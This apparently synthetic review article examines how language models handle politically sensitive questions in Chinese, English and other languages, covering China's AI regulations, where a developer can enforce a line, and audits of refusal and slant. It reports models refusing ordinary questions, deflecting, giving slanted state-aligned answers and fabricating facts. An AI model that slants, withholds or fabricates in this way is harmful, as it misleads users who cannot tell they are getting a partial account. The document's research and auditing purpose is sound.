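# Political alignment of language models across languages: getting the same political answer in Chinese, English and other languages

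## What developers must enforce and where they can enforce it

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to write replies to its users. The same model usually works in many languages, and its developer often wants its answers to follow a political line. In China the state prescribes that line, while a developer elsewhere may only want even-handed answers on contested subjects. Both kinds of developer have to manage political conformity and cross-language consistency, which are easy to confuse. Political conformity is how closely an answer keeps to the line that the developer or a regulator requires. Cross-language consistency is how far a model gives the same answer, in substance, to the same question in different languages.

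Chinese censors keep the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing on 4 June 1989 out of public discussion, which makes it a convenient test. In January 2025 reporters asked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, in English and in Chinese, what significant event occurred on that date. According to Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025), the chatbot responded to the English question by apologizing and saying it could not answer. It gave a long reply to the Chinese question about learning from history and looking to the future, praised the Communist Party and appealed to the "Chinese dream", but did not mention the events themselves. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster with US government funding, reported single exchanges, so this example doesn't show how common the difference is.

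GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, shows a different split between languages. It is an open-weight model, meaning that Zhipu has published its parameters and anyone can run it without the company's software. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested it with 32 English prompts on subjects sensitive to the Party. It gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32, including provocative questions about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The Chinese set had only 16 prompts, all accusatory or provocative in wording, so the two sets do not match perfectly as parallel prompts (translations of one question, used to compare answers across languages). But GLM-Z1 had also answered harshly worded prompts in English, so it did not lack the information.

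A refusal openly declines the request. Deflection withholds what the user asked for without openly declining, as DeepSeek's Chinese reply did. A slanted answer engages with the question but favours one government's account; some studies call this steering, lean or state-aligned framing. These categories can overlap. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a Chinese model that answered a question about internet censorship by explaining that the government manages the internet according to law. It left out the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign sites, so the answer could count as deflection or slant. Another Chinese model plainly fabricated its answer, describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

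An audit that counts only refusals can therefore miss slanted answers and deflections. Two small Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba refused none of Frank's 16 Chinese prompts, yet an automated judge gave both the maximum slant score of five out of five. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that when models do not comply with a political request, they are more likely to deflect if the request is in Chinese. Counting only explicit refusals would then understate how much a model withholds in that language.

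### What the Chinese rules demand

The basic rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 1 lists the state's aims as promoting the healthy development and regulated use of generative AI, preserving national security and the public interest, and protecting the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight.

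Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It bans incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, and content that endangers national security, damages the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines unity and social stability. The banned content also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The same article calls for accurate and reliable output. The Measures do not name Tiananmen, Taiwan or Xinjiang, so companies have to work out for themselves which questions fall under "harming the nation's image". Chinese censorship has long operated this way. Pan and Xu explain that companies police the content, while the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, polices the companies and can impose fines and closures.

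A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities (Article 14). Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator (Article 17). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November 2026, counts 1,245 services that had completed filing by the end of October. A further 955 applications had completed registration, a lighter procedure with local offices for products that use a model already on file. A draft revision of the general rules for internet information services, which date from 2000, would add a section on services that use AI, according to Xinhua's *事关互联网信息服务 国家网信办再次公开征求意见* (2026).

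The numbers are in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its introduction gives "new cybersecurity risks and challenges" as the reason for setting safety baselines. An appendix lists 31 types of risk, and the first group repeats Article 4's political bans almost item by item.

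| Subject | Figure in GB/T 45654-2025 | Provision on languages |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | No use of a source with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Several sources for each language |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates | None |
| Test bank for generated content | At least 2,000 questions; at least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks | Bank must cover each language the service supports |
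| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500; refusal rate of at least 95% | Bank must cover each language the service supports |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500; refusal rate of at most 5% | Bank must cover each language the service supports |

The 5% limit and the 90% pass rate are in the main text and carry more weight than the keyword library, the sizes of the question banks and the two refusal rates, which are in an appendix "for reference". The T in the code marks the document as a recommended standard, but companies have good reason to follow it because the introduction ties it to filing, testing and evaluation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

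Two details matter more than the headline figures. First, the 90% rate applies to the model's own output before any other processing, so a provider cannot reach it by adding a strict filter to a model that often fails. Second, refusals are capped, and the bank of questions that a model must not refuse has to include China's political system, its history, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore cannot comply by having the model decline every question about China. The model has to answer on many of these subjects while avoiding the 31 risks. On paper, this pushes developers from refusal towards slant, but the text alone is not evidence that it has done so in practice.

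### What the rules leave open about other languages

The Measures apply by territory and do not mention language. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The rules therefore cover a Shanghai user's question in English as much as one in Chinese, but not a Chinese-language chatbot open only to users in Singapore. Under Article 20, the regulator may have technical measures taken against services from abroad that break the rules, whatever their language.

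The 2025 standard goes slightly further, with a new clause that requires test banks to cover every supported language. Its forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), was a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It set the same minimum sizes for the keyword library and question banks and the same pass and refusal rates, but mentioned languages only in connection with sources of training data. So Chinese regulators have noticed that a model may behave well in Chinese and badly in English.

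The rules do not set a separate pass rate for each language. If a provider draws a sample of 900 Chinese questions and 100 English ones, the model could fail every English question, pass every Chinese one and still reach 90%. The rules also do not require the same answer in both languages. A model could give the official account in Chinese and decline to answer in English, and both responses would pass.

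### Four places to enforce a line

Developers can first enforce the rules when they choose data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Regulators already pay attention to this stage. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reported that the company Baichuan had dropped questionable data sources and written strict rules for collecting web pages, according to Pan and Xu. Language matters here because decades of censorship have removed much of the material on protests from Chinese sources, while English sources still carry it.

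The next stage is post-training, which uses example answers, preferences or rewards to set how the model behaves. Here a developer can teach a model to decline a question about 4 June or to answer it in approved terms, and the 2025 standard suggests fine-tuning on specially annotated safety data for such purposes. Behavior trained with Chinese examples may carry over only partly to English.

The system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that a service's operator places before the user's message. The operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. However, a model may follow an instruction in Chinese less closely when the user writes in Spanish. System prompts also make test results harder to interpret. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, tested four Chinese models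 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. It cautions that those hosts may add their own system prompts.

Finally, software filters outside the model can block or remove prompts or answers. Language affects keyword filters directly, because they catch only the spellings on their lists. When Radio Free Asia asked in Chinese whether Taiwan was part of China, an answer appeared briefly and was then replaced, apparently by a filter, with a suggestion to change the subject. When the question was in English, the answer stayed on the screen.

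The first two methods change the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, while the other two act on a particular service. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the serving software applies only to that provider's service, whereas a restriction in the weights carries over to every copy and later adaptation of the model. A company in Berlin that downloads a Chinese open-weight model therefore gets the effects of its post-training but not the Chinese provider's filter. Researchers can exclude the provider's filters and system prompt by running the weights themselves, but this doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. A refusal in the public app could come from any of the four methods.

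Developers outside China who want even-handed answers have the same tools and face a similar problem, except that their models err toward Beijing's positions. These models also learn from Chinese text that the state has shaped, so they can give pro-Beijing answers without anyone intending it. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers found OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus giving more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Refusals can also differ by language. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused none of Frank's English prompts but three or four of the 16 Chinese ones (Frank's two tallies differ). It refused only provocatively worded prompts, though, which suggests ordinary caution about inflammatory requests more than a political line. A developer who checks for balance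 only in English would miss both problems.

### Conformity and consistency

The table uses hypothetical answers to the question about 4 June 1989 to show that one of the two properties can hold without the other. Conformity here means agreement with the Chinese official line.

| Conforms to the official line | Answer in Chinese | Answer in English | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both languages | Refusal | Refusal | Yes |
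| In both languages | Official account | Refusal | No |
| In one language | Refusal | Factual account | No |
| In neither | Factual account | The same factual account | Yes |
| In neither | Factual account | Critical account with different main facts | No |

A model that conforms in only one language can't be consistent, while one that conforms in both or neither may or may not be. Real models tend not to fit the table's rows exactly, but some are clearly closest to the middle row. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic.

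When the rates differ that much, the model is certainly inconsistent, but equal rates do not show that it is consistent. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions in Chinese and 40 of the same 100 in English. If it refuses *k* questions in both languages, it refuses 40 − *k* in Chinese only and another 40 − *k* in English only, and it answers the remaining 20 + *k* in both. It therefore treats 20 + 2*k* questions alike, which is all 100 if the two sets of refusals are identical and 20 if they do not overlap. If refusals in the two languages were independent, the expected overlap would be about 16 questions, and the model would treat about 52 alike. An audit that reports only refusal rates cannot distinguish these cases.

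The same arithmetic applies to CEIAS's published counts of how often models inserted official Chinese framing into answers about other countries. For Zhipu's GLM-5, on the ten most sensitive topics, the share rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, so at least 54 of every 100 questions must have changed category with the language. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, the share was roughly 14% in both languages. CEIAS concluded that language did not appear to matter for that model, which may be right, but as many as 28 of every 100 questions could have changed category if the 14% in English and the 14% in Mandarin were different questions.

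## How often models refuse in Chinese and in other languages

Outright refusals are easier to count than slanted answers, so much of the evidence on language and political conformity consists of refusal rates. Researchers give a set of models the same prompts in different languages, mark each reply as a refusal or an answer, and compare the totals. The totals depend on who made the model, which subjects the prompts cover, and how the researchers define a refusal.

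### The same 145 questions in Chinese and English

In June 2023, Pan and Xu wrote 145 prompts about Chinese politics, first in Chinese and then in English, each a request for an account of a person, event, organisation or law. They took the subjects from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China for 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015. They tested seven models from 2023 and two from 2025. For almost all of the models, they ran each prompt in 100 separate conversations.

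| Model | Country | Year | Refusals of Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama2-uncensored | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| GPT-4 | United States | 2023 | 1.6–2.4% |
| Llama 2 | United States | 2023 | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | Under 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |

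The four Chinese models have an average refusal rate of about 35%, and the five American ones about 1%. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, such as the Tiananmen protests, and next most often on ethnic issues, such as those involving Uyghurs and Tibetans. It seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders, policies or historical events. The other Chinese models were similar. Some refusals had no obvious political cause. For example, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest this may be because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

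Eight of the models also received the English prompts (Ernie Bot did not). Pan and Xu report that all eight refused more often in Chinese, though this can't be true of GPT-3.5, which never refused in Chinese. They chart the English rates but don't give the figures. Within each model, the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. On this evidence, refusals depend more on a model's origin than on the language of the prompt.

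That ordering describes averages, and differences between languages still matter to a developer who wants consistent answers. A ten-point gap between languages is much smaller than the gap between 35% and 1%, but it would mean that at least one prompt in ten was refused in one language and answered in the other. Individual models can also differ greatly from the average, as GLM-Z1 did in Frank's tests. The ordering may not hold for political slant. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) studied political bias on US and Chinese issues and found that language had a stronger effect overall than the model's origin.

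Pan and Xu also considered whether Chinese models refuse more because they are technically weaker, or because their makers serve a different market. They chose 30 of the 145 subjects as less sensitive, among them Deng Xiaoping, the 1911 Revolution and the Charity Law, and checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on them. The Chinese models refused far less on these subjects, and the gap with American models shrank. This is good evidence against technical weakness, because a weak model should struggle with these subjects too. It is poorer evidence against gaps in the training data, because a subject that Baidu covers is also one that a model could have learned about from Chinese text. Models that refused only on subjects they had never learned about would produce much the same result.

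Newer models have replaced all nine, so the percentages apply to the first wave of Chinese chatbots and early DeepSeek. They are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### One language in two scripts

Chinese and English differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as in what people have written in them, so a translated prompt is never quite the same as the original. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing Simplified characters, used mostly in mainland China, with Traditional characters, used mostly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The two versions of a prompt contain the same words in the same order, but most of the characters that differ have separate computer codes, so a model can tell the versions apart. The model will also have learned Simplified characters largely from text written under mainland censorship.

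Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They left out Chinese models because they were looking for unintended effects. The prompts asked the models to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects: 582 keywords known to trigger censorship on the Chinese internet, 500 political prisoners and 65 subjects the researchers chose themselves. Another 491 ordinary nouns served as a control. The researchers ran each prompt ten times. In a second round, they wrote the prompts in English and instructed the models to answer in one script or the other.

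| Model | Chinese prompt, Simplified | Chinese prompt, Traditional | English prompt, answer in Simplified | English prompt, answer in Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2,665 | 4,392 | 1,305 | 1,423 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,019 | 2,182 | 875 | 947 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,078 | 1,511 | 700 | 570 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 905 | 677 | 314 | 423 |
| GPT-4o | 726 | 524 | 712 | 674 |
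| Llama 3.2 | 237 | 267 | 161 | 178 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 220 | 282 | 169 | 290 |
| All refusals | 7,850 | 9,835 | 4,236 | 4,505 |

With Chinese prompts, five of the seven models refused more in Traditional than in Simplified, the opposite of what we would expect if censored training text made models refuse. Gemini 1.5 Flash alone accounts for 1,727 of the 1,985 additional refusals. Ahmed and colleagues name GPT-4o as the only model that refused more in Simplified, but their counts show that Gemini 1.5 Pro did too. They treat a significant difference in either direction as potential evidence of censorship bias, so Gemini 1.5 Flash counts as such evidence even though it answered more often in Simplified, the mainland's script. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals of any category, so ordinary safety training explains a good part of these totals.

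Ahmed and colleagues measured the overlap between refusals in Simplified and Traditional script, which most audits omit. With Chinese prompts, the models refused 1,132 subjects at least once, and 767 of these (68%) drew refusals in both scripts. With English prompts, the share was 54%. But these figures pool all seven models, so a subject would count as an overlap even if Claude refused it only in Traditional and GPT-4o refused it only in Simplified.

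To study the answers that were not refusals, they trained a classifier, CensorshipDetector, to judge whether a Chinese text resembles censored or uncensored writing. The censored examples were 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike, a mainland online encyclopedia that must obey the censorship rules, and the uncensored examples came from the Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier was almost perfect on encyclopedia articles held back from training. On news, a harder test because the style is different, it correctly identified 93% of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media and 87% of 2,032 from the Chinese edition of the New York Times, or 91% overall. Before scoring the models' answers, they converted those in Traditional characters to Simplified so that the classifier could not rely on the script.

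With Chinese prompts, the classifier labelled significantly more Simplified than Traditional answers as censored for GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama 3.2. Llama showed the same difference with the ordinary nouns, which suggests that it had little to do with politics. The other three models did not, so their results are stronger evidence of a political difference. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with almost none of their Simplified answers labelled as censored but a substantial share of their Traditional ones. Ahmed and colleagues do not explain this result, which fits poorly with the idea that Simplified script simply brings censored text with it.

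Individual answers can still differ sharply. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese, ChatGPT described their language, festivals and farming and ended with "some tense relations" with the Han majority, but in Traditional Chinese it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

Prompting in English and asking for a Chinese answer halved the refusals, from 17,685 to 8,741. It also cut Gemini 1.5 Flash's gap between scripts from 1,727 to 118. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that this method reduced censorship bias in most models without removing it, and that the language of the prompt and the language of the answer both matter. A separate model that scores sentiment found that every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku still gave more opinionated answers in Traditional than in Simplified Chinese. The classifier gave weaker evidence of remaining bias. It found a significant difference for both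 GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the GPT models also showed one on ordinary nouns, and Sonnet's result only just passed the 5% significance threshold.

That threshold matters because Ahmed and colleagues ran 56 tests on the sensitive subjects and the same 56 on the nouns, without correcting for the number of tests. By their published figures, 32 tests were significant for sensitive subjects and 21 for nouns, while chance alone would produce about three in each group. The excess on sensitive subjects deserves attention, but the results for the nouns show that the two scripts also differ in ways unrelated to censorship, such as regional culture or the amount of training text. The contrast with the nouns is much clearer for refusals of Chinese prompts, where six of the seven models differed between scripts on sensitive subjects and only one did on nouns.

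### Six languages and the Russian models

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, covered more languages and a less China-centred set of subjects. They asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures from around the world. They prompted each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals.

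Two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the model from the French company Mistral refused most in Arabic, while Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused more in Chinese than in other languages. Most of the remaining models refused at similar rates across languages.

Only the Russian models clearly refused most often in their home language. Noels and colleagues read this as a sign that the developers tailored training or moderation to a domestic audience. The refusals themselves support this reading, because GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave the same stock reply to different questions. This suggests that somebody wrote the reply in advance and that a separate check triggered it. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former US president's son, YandexGPT returned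 a search link and a note that many websites had information on the topic. Noels and colleagues count such replies as refusals, but under the definitions used here this one is a deflection.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a study in which Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh asked three Western chatbots about the Russian government in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Google's chatbot in particular followed known Russian information controls more closely when asked in Russian.

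The Arabic results need a different explanation, since a French company has no obvious reason to hold back about politicians mainly in Arabic. Noels and colleagues warn that some refusals are harmless admissions of ignorance, such as a reply from Mistral about "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci, which said that the model relied on training data up to 2023. Models are generally trained on less Arabic than English text, so they may recognise fewer names in Arabic. But Noels and colleagues add that a model could have invented an answer instead of refusing, and that extra caution about certain politicians might itself be a form of censorship.

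Noels and colleagues' finding that Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic does not contradict Pan and Xu's results. Only 57 of the 2,371 figures were born in China, so the average refusal rate across all figures is a poor measure of how models handle Chinese politics. When Noels and colleagues sorted refusals by birthplace, Qwen and DeepSeek refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. The Russian models likewise refused most often about people born in Russia. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, but it tended to leave out facts that most other models mentioned, and a refusal count does not measure such omissions.

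Refusal rates can vary with the country a request is about, even when the language stays the same. *An Export We Don't Want* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested requests for material critical of ten governments. Models refused 34% of requests about the five countries that punish criticism of the authorities and 14% of requests about the five that do not. All the questions were in English, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). An audit that compares Chinese questions about China with English questions about the United States could not separate the effect of the country from the effect of the language.

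Testing a third language can help explain a difference between two others. The developer xlr8harder runs SpeechMap, an open project that tests how models respond to requests for contentious speech. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), SpeechMap asked Chinese models 50 questions that are sensitive in China in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. Chinese companies have little reason to train a model to refuse in Finnish, and mainland censors have had little influence on Finnish text. If a model refuses the same questions in Finnish as in Chinese, the refusal has probably carried over from one language to the other. If it refuses in Chinese and English but answers in Finnish, its developer may have trained it to refuse in the two languages that users and auditors are most likely to try.

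### What counts as a refusal

Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of a few Chinese phrases and had no more than 100 characters. The phrases included "sorry" and "I cannot", but also "I do not know", so a model that did not know the answer could be counted as refusing. A long, evasive reply, such as DeepSeek gave Radio Free Asia in Chinese about 4 June, would count as an answer. They translated the English replies into Chinese and applied the same rule. The rule agreed with human and automated judgments more than 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 60% from one of 1%, but the errors could hide a difference of a few points between languages, especially if they were more common in one of them.

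Ahmed and colleagues also identified refusals by searching for set phrases. Their list included the word "obscene", which could appear in a genuine answer about a sexual subject. They also counted errors from Google's system as refusals, so some of the many refusals by Gemini 1.5 Flash may come from a filter, which may also explain the difference between the scripts.

Noels and colleagues had another language model judge each reply by comparing it with the person's Wikipedia page. This catches refusals in any wording, but the judge also marked it as a refusal when Gemini replied that there were two prominent men named Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. SpeechMap found that the models it considered as judges agreed with GPT-4o a little under 80% of the time, so about one label in five could depend on which model did the grading.

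Studies of slant can hide refusals by excluding them. *Model Audit* (2026) compares how favourably current models describe countries in Chinese and in English, and drops any prompt that a model refused in either language. This is reasonable, because a refusal has no tone to compare. But a model that refuses the most sensitive questions in Chinese is then graded only on the milder ones, and may look more consistent than it is.

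Another weakness is that several of Pan and Xu's translated prompts do not match closely. In some pairs the English is blunter. The Chinese prompt about the famine of 1959 to 1961 uses the official euphemism, "three years of difficulty", while the English says "Great Chinese Famine". Similarly, the Chinese asks about the "June Fourth incident" and the English about the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre". If blunt wording provokes refusals, the English refusal rates are too high and the true gap between languages is larger than the one they measured. In other pairs the Chinese is more pointed. One Chinese prompt asks how China treats Tibetans who go to India for the Dalai Lama's religious ceremonies, while the English mentions only travel to India. These mismatches do not affect the comparison between Chinese and American models, because every model received the same wording.

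All of these studies reached commercial models mainly through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts to a model. People who use a chat app may see more censorship. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that some services shut down whole conversations or suspended accounts. Ernie Bot, for example, would suggest changing the subject and then erase the earlier conversation from the user's history. APIs can have filters too. When Noels and colleagues tested DeepSeek's API, it sometimes returned an error instead of an answer. They also ran Gemini with its default safety filters, to approximate what users of the app see, and found many more refusals than with most filters off. But they list different Gemini versions for the two runs, so the filters may not explain the whole increase.

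### Regulation or training data

Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese models refuse more because regulation forces companies to restrict political content, but they don't claim to have shown this. They compared models at a few points in time and could not vary the rules or the training data. Chinese and American models differ in both and in many other ways. The English prompts don't show whether regulation is the cause, because censored Chinese training text and post-training in Chinese can both affect a model's English answers.

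The American models offer a rough baseline because they have also learned from mainland text. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers use for training, for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, and found 325 of them. Yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused almost none of Pan and Xu's Chinese prompts, so some exposure to censored text is evidently not enough to make a model refuse as often as Chinese models do. This weakens the training-data explanation but does not rule it out, because Chinese companies probably train on a much larger share of such text, which might have a stronger effect.

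ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models, was based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The other three were released later and refused at least three times as often. American models changed little over the same period. Pan and Xu call the pattern suggestive but note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. The comparison also relies on only one early model.

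SpeechMap's data showed that DeepSeek's V3-0324 model was more evasive on sensitive questions than the original V3. China Media Project reports that DeepSeek released this upgrade within several weeks of Chinese government bodies widely adopting its models in early 2025. It thinks that official use led the company to take political compliance more seriously. The Chinese internet cannot have changed much in so short a time, so a change in post-training is a more likely cause than new gaps in the available text. DeepSeek could have made that change without any official request.

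## How far answers favour the official position in each language

Researchers measure slant by judging whether each answer favours the government's account. Most now use other language models as judges, which can score tens of thousands of answers, and the more careful researchers compare a sample of the scores with human judgments. Almost all researchers find more slant in Chinese than in English, even in models from outside China. They disagree more about the size of the difference.

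### Slant in descriptions of sensitive images

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open-weight models that accept both images and text. Seven came from Chinese developers, including four from Alibaba's Qwen series, and the other two were Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2. The researchers collected 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet, Taiwan and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and asked each model to describe them in Simplified Chinese and in English. In further tests, they altered 14 images, in some versions reducing them to silhouettes, and named 52 subjects in text-only prompts. They ran every prompt three times, which gave 21,708 answers, half of them to Chinese prompts.

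Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored them all again. Each judge saw the prompt, the answer, any image and a list of facts that a faithful answer should convey. An answer counted as slanted if it systematically favoured the government by endorsing the official position outright, replacing a sensitive subject with a harmless one, or shifting attention through false balance or complaints about other countries. Describing a documented detention camp as "vocational training" counted as slanted. Neutral statements, such as that someone had been "convicted of inciting subversion", did not count, and neither did random factual errors. The judges scored refusals separately.

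| Models | Slanted, Chinese prompts | Slanted, English prompts | Refused, Chinese prompts | Refused, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 16.0% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Seven Chinese models | 18.7% | 7.1% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Two other models | 6.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 3.6% |

These figures use Opus's scores. Refusals were slightly more common in English, but all nine models gave slanted answers more often in Chinese, by between 3.2 and 26.3 percentage points. The two judges agreed on the direction of this difference for every model.

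Three human experts also labelled 200 of the answers, and a majority considered 41 of them slanted. Opus missed 23 of the 41 and wrongly flagged only three others, so the true rates are probably well above the reported ones.

Yang and colleagues also found that the models slanted 36.5% of their answers and refused another 25% when a subject was named in text, but slanted only 9.8% and refused very few when shown a picture of the same subject. A model can't slant an answer about a person or event it doesn't recognise, which may explain much of this difference. Since 87% of the prompts included an image, the overall rates probably understate how often users would get slanted answers or refusals in a text chat about these subjects.

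About three quarters of the slanted answers replaced the sensitive subject with something harmless. One model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue, which runs past Tiananmen Square, as a "military parade" that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". The models used almost the same mix of techniques in both languages, so the language of the prompt affected how often they slanted their answers but had little effect on how. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but fewer than 5% of the slanted answers.

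### What tripled odds mean

Yang and colleagues summarise the effect of language as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The 16.0% slant rate in Chinese corresponds to odds of about 0.19, roughly three times the odds of about 0.062 for the 5.9% rate. After adjusting for the model's origin and the type of task, they estimate the ratio at 3.67, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.20 to 4.20.

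Tripling the odds usually doesn't triple the probability. A model that slants 10% of its English answers has odds of 1 to 9. Tripling them gives 3 to 9, which is 3 in 12, or 25%. A model that slants 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which triple to 3 to 99, or about 3%. In general, tripling the odds turns a probability *p* into 3*p* / (1 + 2*p*).

| Slanted in English | Slanted in Chinese if the odds triple | Gap in percentage points |
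|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 37% | 64% | 27 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

The same effect on the odds therefore produces a small gap in a model that slants its answers rarely or nearly always, and a large one in a model that slants them fairly often. This helps to explain why the gaps vary so widely among the nine models. Slant rose by 11.6 percentage points in the Chinese models and 4.8 in the other two, but the odds of slant rose about threefold in the Chinese models and about fourfold in the others. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, though they could easily have missed one with only two models from outside China.

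Developers can therefore also narrow the gap between languages by reducing slant in general. If Chinese prompts triple the odds of an answer that favours the official position, cutting a model's English rate of such answers from 10% to 1% shrinks the gap from 15 percentage points to about 2.

The figure of three depends on which judge rates the answers. GPT-5.5 rated 17.6% of answers to Chinese prompts and 8.7% of answers to English prompts as slanted, an odds ratio of about 2.2. The finding that Chinese prompts draw more slanted answers is well supported, but the odds could be closer to double than triple those for English prompts.

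### Fewer refusals and more slant in newer Qwen models

Four of the nine models are successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen series. Their combined rates for both languages show that the handling of sensitive subjects changed from one generation to another.

| Model | Release | Refused | Slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
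| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Slant rose almost sevenfold, while refusals fell by about half, with a small rebound in the newest model. The share of slanted answers that endorsed the official position outright rose from 47% to 75%. Frank's scores for two small Qwen3.5 models fit this pattern, with no refusals and maximum slant. A user who gets a refusal knows that the model is withholding something and can look elsewhere, but a fluent answer that calls a detention camp a training centre gives no such warning.

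The cause is less clear. The later models are slightly larger, and Qwen3.5 has a different architecture. They may also recognise more of the people and events in the pictures, which would give them more opportunities to slant their answers even if Alibaba had not changed its political training. Their answers are also about four times as long, leaving more room for an official phrase. Four models are too few to establish a firm trend. If their order were random, an unbroken rise or fall would still occur in 2 of the 24 orderings, about 8% of the time.

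China lets models refuse at most 5% of permitted questions. This cap may have contributed to the steep rise in slant in late 2025, but it was already in the 2024 rules, so it doesn't explain the rise on its own.

### The gap in current text models

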